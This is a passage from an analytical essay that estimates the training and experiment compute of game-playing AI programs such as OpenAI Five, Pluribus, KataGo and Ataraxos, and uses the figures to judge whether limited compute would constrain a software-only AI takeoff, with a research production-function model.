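OpenAI Five fits the label better because it used a known learning rule and no human games, but OpenAI still described achieving and using that scale as "the bulk of our research effort". At first, its machines played whole games before sending any data for training. By then the data could be several hours old, and learning from it was often useless or harmful. The final system sent data after about 30 seconds of play. In small tests, Berner and colleagues found that a delay of even a few minutes slowed learning significantly, and that using the same data two or three times could halve the speed of learning. With eight uses, the program might never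 learn to play competently. A company with the same chips but a worse training system could therefore have ended up with a much weaker program.

OpenAI also had to keep one training run going for ten months while the game and the program changed. Its engineers developed a technique they called surgery, which moves a trained network into a new design without losing its skill, and used it more than twenty times. When the game's publisher released a new version shortly before the match with OG, OpenAI could switch to it eight days before the match. People who knew Dota 2 well designed the rewards, which Berner and colleagues consider important to the program's success.

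Some of the compute went toward training faster. In one small test, processing eight times as much data per update let the program reach a given skill level 2.5 times sooner but used about 3.2 times as much compute. Berner and colleagues suspect that the speedup is greater later in training, when the program has harder things to learn. OpenAI Five's long training run also included changes that did not work, and a repeat with the finished design took only about a fifth of the compute. The original total therefore overstates how much compute the existing algorithm needed.

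### The four programs on one scale

OpenAI calculated that updating OpenAI Five's network had taken 770 petaflop/s-days of compute by the time of the match with OG, slightly less than the figure in its announcement. At 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP per petaflop/s-day, that is about 7 × 10^22 FLOP.

DeepMind published no such count for AlphaStar, so the figure below is an outside estimate. Each of the twelve programs used 32 of Google's TPUs (chips for neural networks, here in units of eight cores) for 44 days. The estimate assumes that each unit can perform 420 trillion FLOP per second and that training used a third of that capacity. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) also assumes one-third utilization for graphics processors when better information is unavailable, and says such estimates can easily be off by a factor of two.

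The poker figures assume that each core performs 10^10 to 10^11 operations per second. For Libratus, the lower value gives 15 million core-hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^10 = 5.4 × 10^20 operations. Much of the computation in poker is looking up and updating stored numbers, so the lower value is probably more accurate.

| Program | What the estimate uses | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with OpenAI Five |
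|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | 384 TPU units for 44 days, at a third of full speed | About 2 × 10^23 | About 3 times more |
| OpenAI Five | 770 petaflop/s-days | About 7 × 10^22 | – |
| Libratus | 15 million core-hours | 5.4 × 10^20 to 5.4 × 10^21 | 13 to 130 times less |
| Pluribus | 12,400 core-hours | 4.5 × 10^17 to 4.5 × 10^18 | 16,000 to 160,000 times less |

The top two rows measure slightly different things. OpenAI's figure leaves out the graphics processors that chose actions during the games, which cost about as much as those that updated the network. AlphaStar's figure includes both jobs, each of which used half of the TPU cores. If we counted only the updates, AlphaStar's figure would fall to about 10^23, close to OpenAI Five's.

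Neither figure includes the CPUs that ran the games. Comparing their core-hours with Libratus's gives a rough check without converting to FLOP. OpenAI Five used between 80,000 and 172,800 CPUs for 180 days of training. If each counts as one core, that is roughly 350 to 750 million core-hours, or 23 to 50 times Libratus's total. AlphaStar used the equivalent of about 50,000 cores for 44 days, or 53 million core-hours, only 3.5 times Libratus's total.

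The gap between Libratus and OpenAI Five also depends on which estimate of Libratus's compute is right. Communications of the ACM reported about 25 million core-hours, including the computing done during the match and overnight. At that figure, OpenAI Five would have used 8 to 80 times as much compute as Libratus. Brown's slides give 3 million core-hours, which would make it 65 to 650 times as much.

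The most extreme comparisons all involve Pluribus. The Register (2019) calculated that renting AlphaStar's TPUs would have cost about $3.2 million, some 22,000 times the $144 for Pluribus, although the Pluribus figure assumes the cheaper rate for spare capacity. Libratus is the fairer comparison because, like OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, it was the first program to reach its level. It was the best poker program in 2017, before Brown and Sandholm had found a way to stop the search early, and it ran on a supercomputer. At that time, poker also looked like a game that needed a lot of compute.

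## How much experimenting came before the final training runs?

The training figures for Pluribus and its rivals leave out most of the compute used to develop their methods. A company relying on automated researchers would need that compute too, so what matters for a takeoff is all the compute used to find a working method. Suppose researchers test 500 ideas before finding one worth a full training run. If each test uses a hundredth of the compute of that run, the tests together use five times as much as the run. If each uses a tenth, they use fifty times as much. Better researchers could need fewer tests, but the minimum size of a test depends largely on the problem.

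None of the developers published a full account of their discovery cost, though they left enough figures for rough estimates.

### Poker's small test games

Poker researchers can test ideas on tiny versions of the game. Kuhn poker has three cards and one betting round, and Leduc hold'em has six cards and two rounds. A laptop can solve either one quickly and can also calculate a strategy's exploitability, which is how much worse the strategy does than an equilibrium strategy when each faces its worst possible opponent.

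Suppose the pot holds $100 and a player, who has a winning hand half the time, may bet another $100. The best strategy is to bet every winning hand and bluff with half of the losing ones, which earns at least $75 a hand on average. A player who bluffs with every losing hand earns only $50 against an opponent who always calls, so that strategy's exploitability is $25 a hand. The flaw might never show up in a match, because an equilibrium opponent, who calls half the time, would lose the same $75 a hand to both strategies.

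Full no-limit hold'em is far too large for this calculation, so Brown and Sandholm first tested Libratus's search on intermediate-sized games with two or three betting rounds and at most three bet sizes. Solving the last round during play, with the fixed payment that protects against an opponent who changes strategy, cut exploitability by more than a factor of four in every game. Without that protection, search did even better in one game, but in another it made the strategy nearly ten times more exploitable than using no search. A researcher who had tested only the game where unprotected search did better would have drawn the wrong conclusion, but testing a second small game takes little compute.

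Research groups next tested their programs against each other in the Annual Computer Poker Competition, which gave them strong opponents. Libratus's blueprint alone lost to the 2016 winner, Baby Tartanian8, by 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand (95% interval ±15), so the match showed no clear difference between them. With its full search, Libratus won by 63 thousandths (±28). Baby Tartanian8 had beaten its two closest rivals by only 12 and 24. Brown and Sandholm also used data from the competition, choosing many of Libratus's bet sizes based on those that earlier leading programs used most.

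### What did Libratus and Pluribus cost to develop?

Published figures for Libratus run from 3 million to 25 million core-hours, probably because they count different things:

| Source | Core-hours | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Brown's slides | 3 million | Probably the final training run |
| TOP500 | About 15 million | Building Libratus, according to Sandholm |
| Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center | 19 million | Calculating its strategy, apart from nightly updates |
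| Communications of the ACM | About 25 million | Includes the match and nightly updates |

The second figure comes from TOP500's *Bridges supercomputer used to build AI model for beating humans at poker*, and the third from Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *PSC System Powers Libratus, and More*. A later article, Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Life Isn't Chess*, reports 15 million core-hours over two months, which would keep about 10,000 cores busy continuously. But Sandholm and Brown (2017), in *Science AMA Series*, mention only about 4,700 cores. A run of 3 million core-hours would take just under four weeks on that many cores, so the 15 million probably includes runs other than the final one.

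The match accounts for most of the rest. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, Libratus used about 600 of the supercomputer's 846 nodes during the competition. Running 600 nodes with 28 cores each day and night for 20 days would add about 8 million core-hours, bringing the total to between 23 and 27 million. If this reading is right, the final run took a fifth or a sixth of the compute spent before the match.

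Nobody has published the total compute used to develop Pluribus, which built on years of earlier work. Brown and Sandholm disclose in their statement of competing interests that most of the program is older code from Sandholm's laboratory. IJCAI's *Libratus live demonstration* describes Libratus as the product of two decades of research at the same laboratory. TOP500 gives 2 to 3 million core-hours for Claudico. Adding that to the figures for Baby Tartanian8 and Libratus gives 19 to 30 million core-hours, roughly 1,500 to 2,400 times what Pluribus used for training. At the rate behind the $144 estimate, this would cost $220,000 to $350,000.

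That total leaves out small experiments, older programs and any failed versions of Pluribus. But much of it went into making Libratus strong enough to beat professionals, rather than into testing ideas that Pluribus later used. Brown and Sandholm tested the idea that saved the most compute, stopping the search early, in Modicum, whose blueprint took 700 core-hours. Libratus may have helped by showing that search was worth pursuing, but they didn't need another run as large as Libratus to find a form of search that used less compute.

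### Rerun: training the Dota program again

After the match with OG, OpenAI trained a second Dota 2 program from scratch to check that its finished design worked. This run, called Rerun, used the final network, game version and training setup from the start. Berner and colleagues report that it took 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days, compared with 770 ± 50 for OpenAI Five at the time of the match. Rerun began on 18 May 2019 and lasted about two months. They give two end dates, 12 June and 12 July, but only the later one fits that length. Rerun reached a win rate of over 98% against the final OpenAI Five, and it was still improving when OpenAI stopped it.

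OpenAI Five used about 620 petaflop/s-days more than Rerun, which is roughly the extra compute needed because OpenAI didn't know the final design in advance. OpenAI Five trained for months on older versions of the game, at first with a smaller network, while its developers experimented with its settings. OpenAI could not have started with Rerun, because its researchers learned what the final design should be from the original run. But part of the difference may come from repeatedly changing a trained network, since OpenAI Five levelled off below the skill that Rerun reached.

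OpenAI also saved compute by not restarting training after each of its twenty major changes. If it had restarted every time and used as much compute as it did for Rerun, the total would have been 3,000 petaflop/s-days. Berner and colleagues estimate that the project would have taken 40 months instead of ten, though OpenAI would probably have made fewer changes.

The gap between the two runs leaves out much of the compute used for discovery. Both totals cover only the updates to the network, which were about 30% of the cost in dollars, and exclude side experiments, false starts and earlier programs. In *OpenAI Five Benchmark*, the writer gwern quotes OpenAI's estimates for three earlier versions: 8 petaflop/s-days for a one-against-one program, 40 for a version from early June 2018 and 190 for one from early August. The August version may overlap with the main run, which began on 30 June.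 If there is no overlap, the three versions add about 30% to OpenAI Five's total.

In side experiments on questions such as the effect of out-of-date training data, Berner and colleagues trained programs for about a week at an eighth of Rerun's scale. At Rerun's average rate, one such test would take about 2.4 petaflop/s-days, or 2 × 10^20 FLOP. That is about one-sixtieth of Rerun's compute, but roughly 50 to 500 times as much as all of Pluribus's training. They give no total for these tests, but OpenAI wrote that by the defeats of August 2018 it was already devoting the vast majority of the project's compute to a single model, so side experiments were probably a small share from then on.

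The cost of experiments limited what OpenAI could learn. Berner and colleagues say it was impractical to investigate every detail of the program and its training, so they settled many details, including some large ones, through early trials or left them unchanged for historical reasons. Small tests were enough to settle some important choices. Of the learning rules they considered, PPO was the first to show any progress, and they kept it.

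Other questions could be tested only on a program that already played well. Berner and colleagues expected only skilled programs to plan far ahead, so they tested longer planning horizons by continuing to train a strong one. Longer horizons improved its play, up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes. Results from training with fewer heroes could also mislead them. Going from five heroes to 18 had barely slowed training, so OpenAI did not expect the trouble it ran into with 25.

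### Fishtest: billions of chess games

The compute used to find improvements to Stockfish, a free chess program, is instead spread across a huge number of small tests. Developers submit proposed changes to a system called Fishtest, and volunteers' computers play the changed program against the current one. A running statistical test stops the games once the evidence for or against the change is clear enough, so testing a bad idea usually takes less compute.

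Even a useful change may take tens of thousands of games to detect. Playing strength is usually measured on the Elo scale, where a larger rating difference means a higher expected score for the stronger player. A change worth 3 Elo points raises the expected score against the old version from 50% to only 50.43%. If there were no draws, that gain would equal two standard errors after about 54,000 games.

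By June 2026, Fishtest had used more than 20,200 years of processor time to play over 10 billion games, according to Wikipedia's *Stockfish (chess)*. If this counts time on single cores, it comes to about 177 million core-hours, which is about 14,000 times as many as Pluribus's training used and 12 times the 15 million used for Libratus. But each game takes about a minute of processor time, so a test of 54,000 games would use around 950 core-hours, less than a tenth of what Pluribus used.

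Stockfish gained 120 Elo in the first 12 months after its developers began testing changes on volunteers' computers through Fishtest, enough to score about two thirds of the points against its earlier self. In the release notes for Stockfish 17.1, the developers call reliable testing resources "key for the progress of the engine". With a fixed number of computers, more programmers would mostly lengthen the queue of changes waiting to be tested.

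### Predicting large boards from small ones

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) studied whether experiments that use little compute could predict the results of experiments that use much more. He used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. The rules are the same on a board of any size, but playing well is much harder on larger boards.

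Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 with AlphaZero, a self-play method that DeepMind had used for chess and Go. In AlphaZero, a neural network suggests moves, a search looks ahead to improve on them, and the network then learns from the improved choices. His networks ranged from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Training them all took about 500 hours on consumer graphics cards. He rated the models by playing them against one another, and fixed the top of the scale using MoHex, a program that can play perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

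For the best models at each level of compute, strength followed a simple pattern between random and perfect play:

Elo = 510 × log₁₀(training FLOP) − 430 × board width − 4,400

Perfect play is at zero, so the formula gives the compute needed to reach it, which is about 7 × 10^12 FLOP on a 5×5 board and about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP on a 9×9 board. Each extra row and column multiplies the compute by about seven. When Jones fitted the pattern to small boards only, it accurately predicted performance on larger ones, and the prediction error shrank exponentially as he included more board sizes.

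Jones also varied how many positions the programs searched during play. On the 9×9 board, ten times more training compute could replace about fifteen times more search, until the search was down to a single position. If that rate held over his whole range, searching 512 positions would be worth about 200 times more training. That is a large factor, but smaller than the few thousand that Modicum's results suggest for poker.

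Jones warned that the smooth pattern might be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that later researchers found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago, but these are also simple board games. A more serious limitation for the takeoff question is that Jones did not test whether a new idea that wins on a small board would also win on a large one. He predicted only how much compute a known method would need. Some of his own design choices might not carry over. For example, he didn't need the large stores of past games that other projects used to keep training from going in circles, but he didn't know whether this was because of the game, the small boards or the small networks.

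### Which games needed large experiments?

The table compares the approximate size of one experiment in four of these projects. For poker and chess, it assumes 10^10 to 10^11 operations per core per second, as in the earlier comparison of training compute.

| Game | One experiment | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Poker | Modicum's blueprint, 700 core-hours | 2.5 × 10^16 to 2.5 × 10^17 |
| Chess | A Fishtest trial of 54,000 games | 3.4 × 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 |
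| Hex | One of Jones's largest training runs | About 10^17 |
| Dota 2 | A week at an eighth of Rerun's scale | 2 × 10^20 |

Poker's main ideas did not need large experiments. Researchers could measure a strategy's weaknesses exactly in small games and then test the idea in the full game with less compute than Pluribus used. Beating professionals took much more compute at first, mostly because the method was inefficient. Small experiments were also enough in Hex, at least for predicting the performance of a method Jones already had. Stockfish's individual tests are just as small, but its developers need so many that total compute still matters.

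Dota 2 needed large experiments because some of the most important questions arose only once a program was skilled. StarCraft II was probably similar. DeepMind's tests of AlphaStar's components were much shorter than the league training, but each still used well over a hundred times as much compute as Pluribus's training. One small Dota test used roughly 800 to 8,000 times as much compute as training the blueprint for the poker program Modicum.

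## How typical are these games of AI research?

OpenAI Five took at least 16,000 times as much compute to train as Pluribus, but the two projects differed in their games, budgets and goals as well as their ideas. Comparing earlier and later programs for the same game is a fairer way to measure the value of ideas. In Go, better methods cut training compute about fiftyfold. In Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, the cost of training fell about 500-fold, although newer chips explain part of that.

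### What else differed between the projects

Poker's compact rules suit exact calculation, and an opponent in Texas hold'em can hold only 1,326 different pairs of cards. According to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025), poker's search methods need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows, so they work only when players hide little. Researchers have no comparably exact way to calculate what a change to a language model will do. Poker therefore probably makes ideas look more powerful than they would be in most AI research.

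OpenAI Five and AlphaStar used large neural networks to process thousands of numbers describing a battlefield. Language models also learn from rich and varied inputs, so in this respect the two programs are a better guide to AI research than poker is. That favours the argument that compute would limit a takeoff. But both games ran on commercial software made for human players, which took tens of thousands of processor cores to run. This increased the compute the projects needed without making the games harder to learn.

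A recent program for the online strategy game Generals.io shows what a faster simulator can do. Players spread armies across a partly hidden map and try to capture the enemy general. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) introduces a simulator that runs more than 40 million frames a second on one graphics processor (GPU). After seven days of training on four GPUs, the program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. This shows that a program can learn long-term planning with hidden information without thousands of chips. Generals.io is much simpler than StarCraft II, though, so the result doesn't show that a program could learn StarCraft II with as little compute.

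The teams also had different incentives to save compute. Brown and Sandholm worked at a university and could choose problems that fit their budget. OpenAI was willing to spend extra compute to finish sooner, so its total overstates what Dota 2 required and makes compute look like a tighter limit than it was. The poker results are biased the other way, because a team with a small budget tends to succeed on problems that need little compute.

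The published totals for Dota 2 and StarCraft II probably understate the compute needed to master those games, because OpenAI Five played a reduced version of Dota 2 and AlphaStar did not have to beat the world's best players.

### Go: from AlphaGo Zero to KataGo

In Go, two players place stones on a 19×19 grid to surround territory. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, after learning from 30 million positions in games between human experts, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned entirely through self-play, without human games, using an early form of the AlphaZero method that Jones later applied to Hex.

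Training AlphaGo Zero took far more hardware than the four TPUs some accounts mention, which it used only to play. AlphaZero trained on 5,000 TPUs for several days, or about 41 TPU-years, according to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019). Facebook then reproduced the method in an open program, ELF OpenGo, using 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years.

David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, built KataGo. It overtook ELF OpenGo after training for 19 days on about 27 GPUs (1.4 GPU-years). Both programs trained on the same model of GPU, so newer hardware explains none of the fiftyfold reduction in training compute. KataGo also won 60–64% of the games in each of three 400-game matches against ELF OpenGo, which confirms that it was at least as strong.

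Many of KataGo's improvements help the network learn more from each game. AlphaZero learns only who won, so a loss doesn't show which part of the board the network misjudged. KataGo also predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, and comparing that prediction with the final position shows where the mistake was. KataGo also varies the depth of its search, because learning to choose good moves takes deep search but learning to judge who is winning takes many finished games. It searches deeply on a quarter of its turns and quickly on the rest, so it can finish more games with the same compute.

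Wu removed six such improvements one at a time and found that training then took between 1.25 and 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. The six factors multiply to about 9. The two improvements that rely on the rules or tactics of Go contribute a factor of about 2.6, and the four more general ones a factor of about 3.6. Wu suspects that 9 is too low because several improvements helped more as training went on, and he attributes some of the remaining difference to engineering.

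Each of these tests ran for about two days on roughly 20 GPUs and used about 8% as much compute as the main run. If the GPUs ran at a third of their full speed, each test took around 10^20 FLOP, close to the compute used in a small Dota test. Three of the improvements had little effect early in training, so a much shorter test might have led Wu to drop them. He could run only a limited number of tests and mostly guessed how much weight to give each new prediction. A shortage of compute therefore restricted the search for ideas even in one of the best examples of ideas replacing compute.

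### Stratego: from DeepNash to Ataraxos

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other player's flag. A piece's rank usually stays hidden until the piece fights. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, far too many for the search methods that worked in poker.

DeepMind's DeepNash learned Stratego through self-play and used almost no search during play. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) report in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that DeepNash trained on 1,024 TPU nodes and won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon, where it reached third place. They don't give the length of the training run, but one of them later recalled that it took two to three months. From this, Sokota and colleagues estimate that the run cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices.

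Sokota and colleagues trained their own program, Ataraxos, for less than $8,000, using 16 H100 GPUs for a week and four more for four days. In 2025 it played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, and won 15, drew four and lost one. DeepNash was probably much weaker, since it lost to Niemeijer and most of the other highly ranked players it met at the 2023 world championship. Sokota and colleagues also argue that DeepNash's opponents on Gravon were far below the top level, though they have an interest in the comparison favouring their own program. They asked DeepMind for a match between the two programs, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

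The 500-fold fall in cost overstates the contribution of better methods because an H100 does more arithmetic per dollar than an older TPU. The estimate for DeepNash implies a price of about $2 an hour per node. If each node is one chip as fast as the figure used earlier for AlphaStar's TPUs, it could perform about 105 trillion FLOP per second, compared with nearly 1,000 trillion for an H100. On those assumptions, DeepNash used about 50 to 80 times as much arithmetic as Ataraxos. The number of training games, which doesn't depend on hardware, fell by a factor of 34, from 5.5 billion to about 160 million.

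Self-play in games with hidden information can keep cycling through the same strategies, as it does in StarCraft II. Ataraxos limits this with a penalty for moving too far from a reference strategy. It begins with a strong penalty and large updates, and reduces both as training continues. It also learns only from moves that turned out much better or much worse than expected, which made each round of training about 2.5 times faster and improved the results.

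Search helped Ataraxos less than it helped the poker programs. It raised the program's rating from 2,095 to 2,218, enough to score about two thirds of the points against the version without search. In Barrage, a smaller form of Stratego, the network beat three of the four top-ranked players without search. Most of the reduction in compute for Stratego therefore came from better training, after the main shortcut used in poker had proved unusable.

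### Did the cheaper programs depend on the expensive ones?

KataGo depended heavily on earlier projects. It took its overall design from AlphaZero, the practice of starting with a small network and enlarging it from the volunteer project Leela Zero, and the idea of predicting the opponent's reply from an earlier Facebook program. DeepMind also helped by showing what worked. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) reports that attempts to copy the original AlphaGo failed, partly because outsiders lacked its database of human games, and that new attempts spread quickly after AlphaGo Zero showed that self-play was enough.

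But coming later did not by itself reduce the compute needed. ELF OpenGo also came after AlphaZero and used its published method, yet it took 74 GPU-years. KataGo needed both the earlier work and new ideas to use less compute.

Ataraxos depended less on DeepNash, though the two programs describe the board in similar ways. For example, both networks receive the probability that each hidden piece has a given rank, calculated as if the opponent had played at random. Sokota and colleagues may have learned this from DeepNash, but their training and search methods build mainly on their own earlier research. Ataraxos was also the first Stratego program to beat the best humans, so no expensive program had already shown that this was possible.

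Needing a predecessor that took a lot of compute to train is a smaller problem for a software-only takeoff than it may seem, because an AI company already has one that works. Its automated researchers could look for ways to train the next system with less compute. It is less clear whether they could also reach new levels of ability without more compute. Ataraxos did this in Stratego. In Go, developers went back to adding compute. By 2022, KataGo's latest networks had used the equivalent of more than 15,000 GPU-days, about 30 times as much as its original run, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

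The table compares programs for the same game. The figures cover only the final training runs.

| Game | Earlier program | Later program | Reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | ELF OpenGo: 74 GPU-years | KataGo: 1.4 GPU-years | About 50 times |
| Stratego | DeepNash: 1,024 TPU nodes for 2–3 months | Ataraxos: 16 GPUs for a week, plus 4 for four days | About 50–80 times (about 500 times in cost) |
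| Two-player poker | Baby Tartanian8: about 2 million core-hours | Modicum: 700 core-hours | About 2,900 times |

These reductions in compute are large, but much smaller than the difference between Pluribus and OpenAI Five. Even if a better method had cut its compute by a factor of 50, OpenAI Five would still have used 320 to 3,200 times as much as Pluribus. Poker also stands out in the table, which suggests that its structure allows unusually large reductions.

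### Which results become famous?

People cite Pluribus in arguments about takeoff largely because it cost so little to train. Suppose 100 research groups each try a new idea for training a strong program on a small budget. Two succeed and publish their results, while most of the others publish nothing. A reader sees two cheap successes and few, if any, failures, and can't tell how often such ideas work. A company with fixed hardware would need to know this, because every failure uses some of its experiment compute.

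Comparing programs for the same game does not remove this bias. KataGo and Ataraxos are well known because they saved so much compute. If other teams tried and failed to cut the compute needed for another game, there may be no paper to include in the comparison.

Other kinds of selection make compute look more important than it is. The most attention goes to the first victory over human champions, which tends to come from an unrefined program that uses a lot of compute. A company that has just won has little reason to spend another year reducing its program's compute use, so more efficient methods may exist that nobody has looked for. It would be fairer to sample every game in which a program reached the top human level during a given period, and record how much compute the best method needed five years later.

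### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

People used game programs as evidence about an intelligence explosion before Pluribus existed. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that a single AI project could rapidly pull far ahead of the rest of the world, an outcome they called "foom". Hanson expected progress to depend on many tools and large stocks of knowledge, built up by many organisations, so that no project would gain such a lead.

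In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counts AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his view. If great skill requires a large stock of knowledge and many specialised parts, removing them should make a program worse. AlphaGo Zero trained without human games or handcrafted features and used one network instead of its predecessor's two, yet it passed the best humans after three days of self-play and became the strongest version of AlphaGo. DeepMind had also moved well ahead of other groups. Yudkowsky thought this was due to Google's TPUs, which others couldn't get, DeepMind's rare expertise, or both.

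Hanson had replied by early November, when *MIRI's November 2017 Newsletter* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) noted the exchange. He pointed out that computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks such as sorting lists, and that these had not produced general intelligence. AlphaGo Zero could be one more such tool. The disagreement was about how complex a system must be to do many things well, and he thought the best evidence would come from systems that do so. One narrow program built around a simple method is therefore weak evidence.

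Later events weakened both positions. DeepMind lost its lead in Go when Facebook matched its results with commercially available GPUs, and Wu then did so with fewer than 30. Language models undercut part of Hanson's objection because they are broad as well as simple. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, pointed out in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay that GPT-2 and GPT-3 used a standard design and a huge amount of compute to beat many specialised programs. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that simple designs can achieve a lot, but it is poor evidence for a software-only takeoff, since so much of the improvement came from compute.

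In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says his mind could be changed by evidence such as large, sudden innovations that greatly improve a system. Depth-limited search in poker looks like such an innovation, if Brown and Sandholm are even roughly right that it saved five orders of magnitude. KataGo's many modest improvements fit Hanson's expectations better. But a software-only takeoff could come from either kind of progress, as long as finding the improvements doesn't take too much compute.

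### Why experiments are cheaper in games

*AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI* (2018) argues that Go belongs to the easiest class of AI problems, partly because it takes little compute to simulate and is easy to score. Both properties also reduce the compute needed for research.

The simulator is probably the greater advantage. Sokota and colleagues designed theirs to simulate about 10 million moves a second, so a researcher can test an idea on millions of new games that follow the real rules exactly. A company that wants an AI system to manage a software project has no such simulator. It has to collect examples from people or let the system attempt realistic tasks, each of which may take minutes or hours. Dota 2 and StarCraft II fall in between, because their simulators are exact but slow.

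Games have a clear score, which makes it easy to tell whether a change has helped. During training, KataGo adopted a new network only if it won at least 100 of 200 games against the current one. Small improvements can take far more games to detect, as Stockfish's developers found, but it is still clear what counts as an improvement. A change to a language model might make it better at mathematics and worse at writing, so its developers need many tests and sometimes human judges.

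Fixed rules let researchers build on old results. Wu could download ELF OpenGo's finished network and measure when KataGo overtook it. Developers of general AI systems have to keep replacing their tests as models master them, so it is harder to compare a new method with one from several years ago. OpenAI had a milder version of this problem when updates to Dota 2 changed the game during training.

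A game program also needs only one skill, so it can be small and can use shortcuts that work nowhere else. One of KataGo's six improvements speeds up training by a factor of 1.55 by giving the network information about particular Go tactics and slightly changing how games end. A similar shortcut for a general system would improve only one of its many abilities, and its developers would have to check that the others had not got worse.

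All four differences mean that experiments take less compute in games, so evidence from games probably overstates how much automated researchers could discover on fixed hardware. But language-model researchers can often start from a trained model and change only the last stage of training, or improve the software around the model without training it at all. Most of these game projects lacked that advantage. KataGo, for example, had to learn Go from random play in every test. AlphaStar's reliance on human games shows how valuable such a head start can be.

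## What would the game cases have to show in a model of takeoff?

The game results show how much compute a method needed once someone had found it. A software-only takeoff depends on how much faster research would go if the number of researchers grew enormously while the stock of chips stayed the same. Economists model this with a production function, an equation that relates inputs to output. None of the game projects measured the function's key parameter, σ, although games would be a good place to measure it.

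### The research production function

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu set out a standard version in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* The quality of a company's algorithms, *A*, improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

- *K* is experiment compute, and *L* is research labour, human or automated.
- *F* combines the two into a single quantity of research effort.
- λ (lambda) is at most 1. Below 1, doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of improvement, because researchers partly duplicate one another's work.
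- φ (phi) describes how earlier progress affects later progress. Below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last.
- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall speed.

They give *F* a constant elasticity of substitution:

F(K, L) = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ (gamma) is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. The elasticity σ measures how readily a company swaps one input for the other. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company minimising its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by about σ%. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ), the form that Davidson and Houlden used for their 60% estimate.

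When σ is below 1, ρ is negative. A negative power of a large number is close to zero, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and the formula approaches

F = [γK^ρ]^(1/ρ) = γ^(1/ρ) × K

Labour has dropped out. However many researchers the company adds, research effort can't rise above this ceiling unless *K* rises too.

To see how much σ matters, measure both inputs relative to today, so that K = 1, L = 1 and research runs at a pace of 1. Give compute and labour equal weights (γ = 0.5) and ignore duplication (λ = 1). Now multiply labour by 100 and leave compute alone. With σ at about 0.71, ρ is −0.4, and

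F = [0.5 + 0.5 × 100^(−0.4)]^(−2.5) = 0.579^(−2.5) ≈ 3.9

Research goes 3.9 times faster, and even unlimited labour would make it only 5.7 times faster. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

| σ | Pace with 2 times the labour | Pace with 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.71 | 1.38 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 | None |
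| 2.58 | 1.47 | 35 | None |

Doubling labour gives almost the same result for every σ from 0.71 to 2.58. The results differ greatly only when labour grows many times over, which has rarely happened in any research field without compute or equipment growing as well.

The pace and its ceiling also depend on the weights. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute accounts for about two thirds of AI companies' research spending. If γ is two thirds, 100 times the labour gives a pace of only 4.6 at σ = 1, and the ceiling at σ = 0.71 falls from 5.7 to 2.8.

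### When does the loop accelerate?

After full automation, better algorithms let the same chips run more automated researchers, so *L* grows in step with *A*. Whitfill and Wu work out when this makes progress explosive while the hardware stays fixed:

- If σ is above 1, φ + λ must exceed 1. This is the same as saying that the returns to research effort, r = λ/(1 − φ), must exceed 1.
- If σ equals 1, φ + (1 − γ)λ must exceed 1, so *r* must exceed 1/(1 − γ). With equal weights, that means an *r* above 2.
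- If σ is below 1, φ itself must exceed 1.

The last condition, φ above 1, is very demanding because it means progress would accelerate even with a fixed team of human researchers and no automation. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, and Cunningham and colleagues note that the corresponding figure is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. So in this model, a σ below 1 practically rules out a lasting explosion, although research could still run several times faster than today for a while.

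That conclusion assumes that *K* stays fixed, but a company may be able to run more experiments on the same chips. Suppose better algorithms reduce the compute needed for an experiment as fast as they reduce the compute needed to run a researcher. Then both inputs grow in proportion to *A*. Doubling both inputs doubles *F*, so research effort does too, and the condition becomes r > 1 whatever the value of σ. This is the algebra behind Forethought's reply that efficient software allows more experiments. If experiments have to grow in size with the main training run, the ceiling applies again, so the result can depend more on what *K* measures than on σ.

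### Estimates from four AI companies

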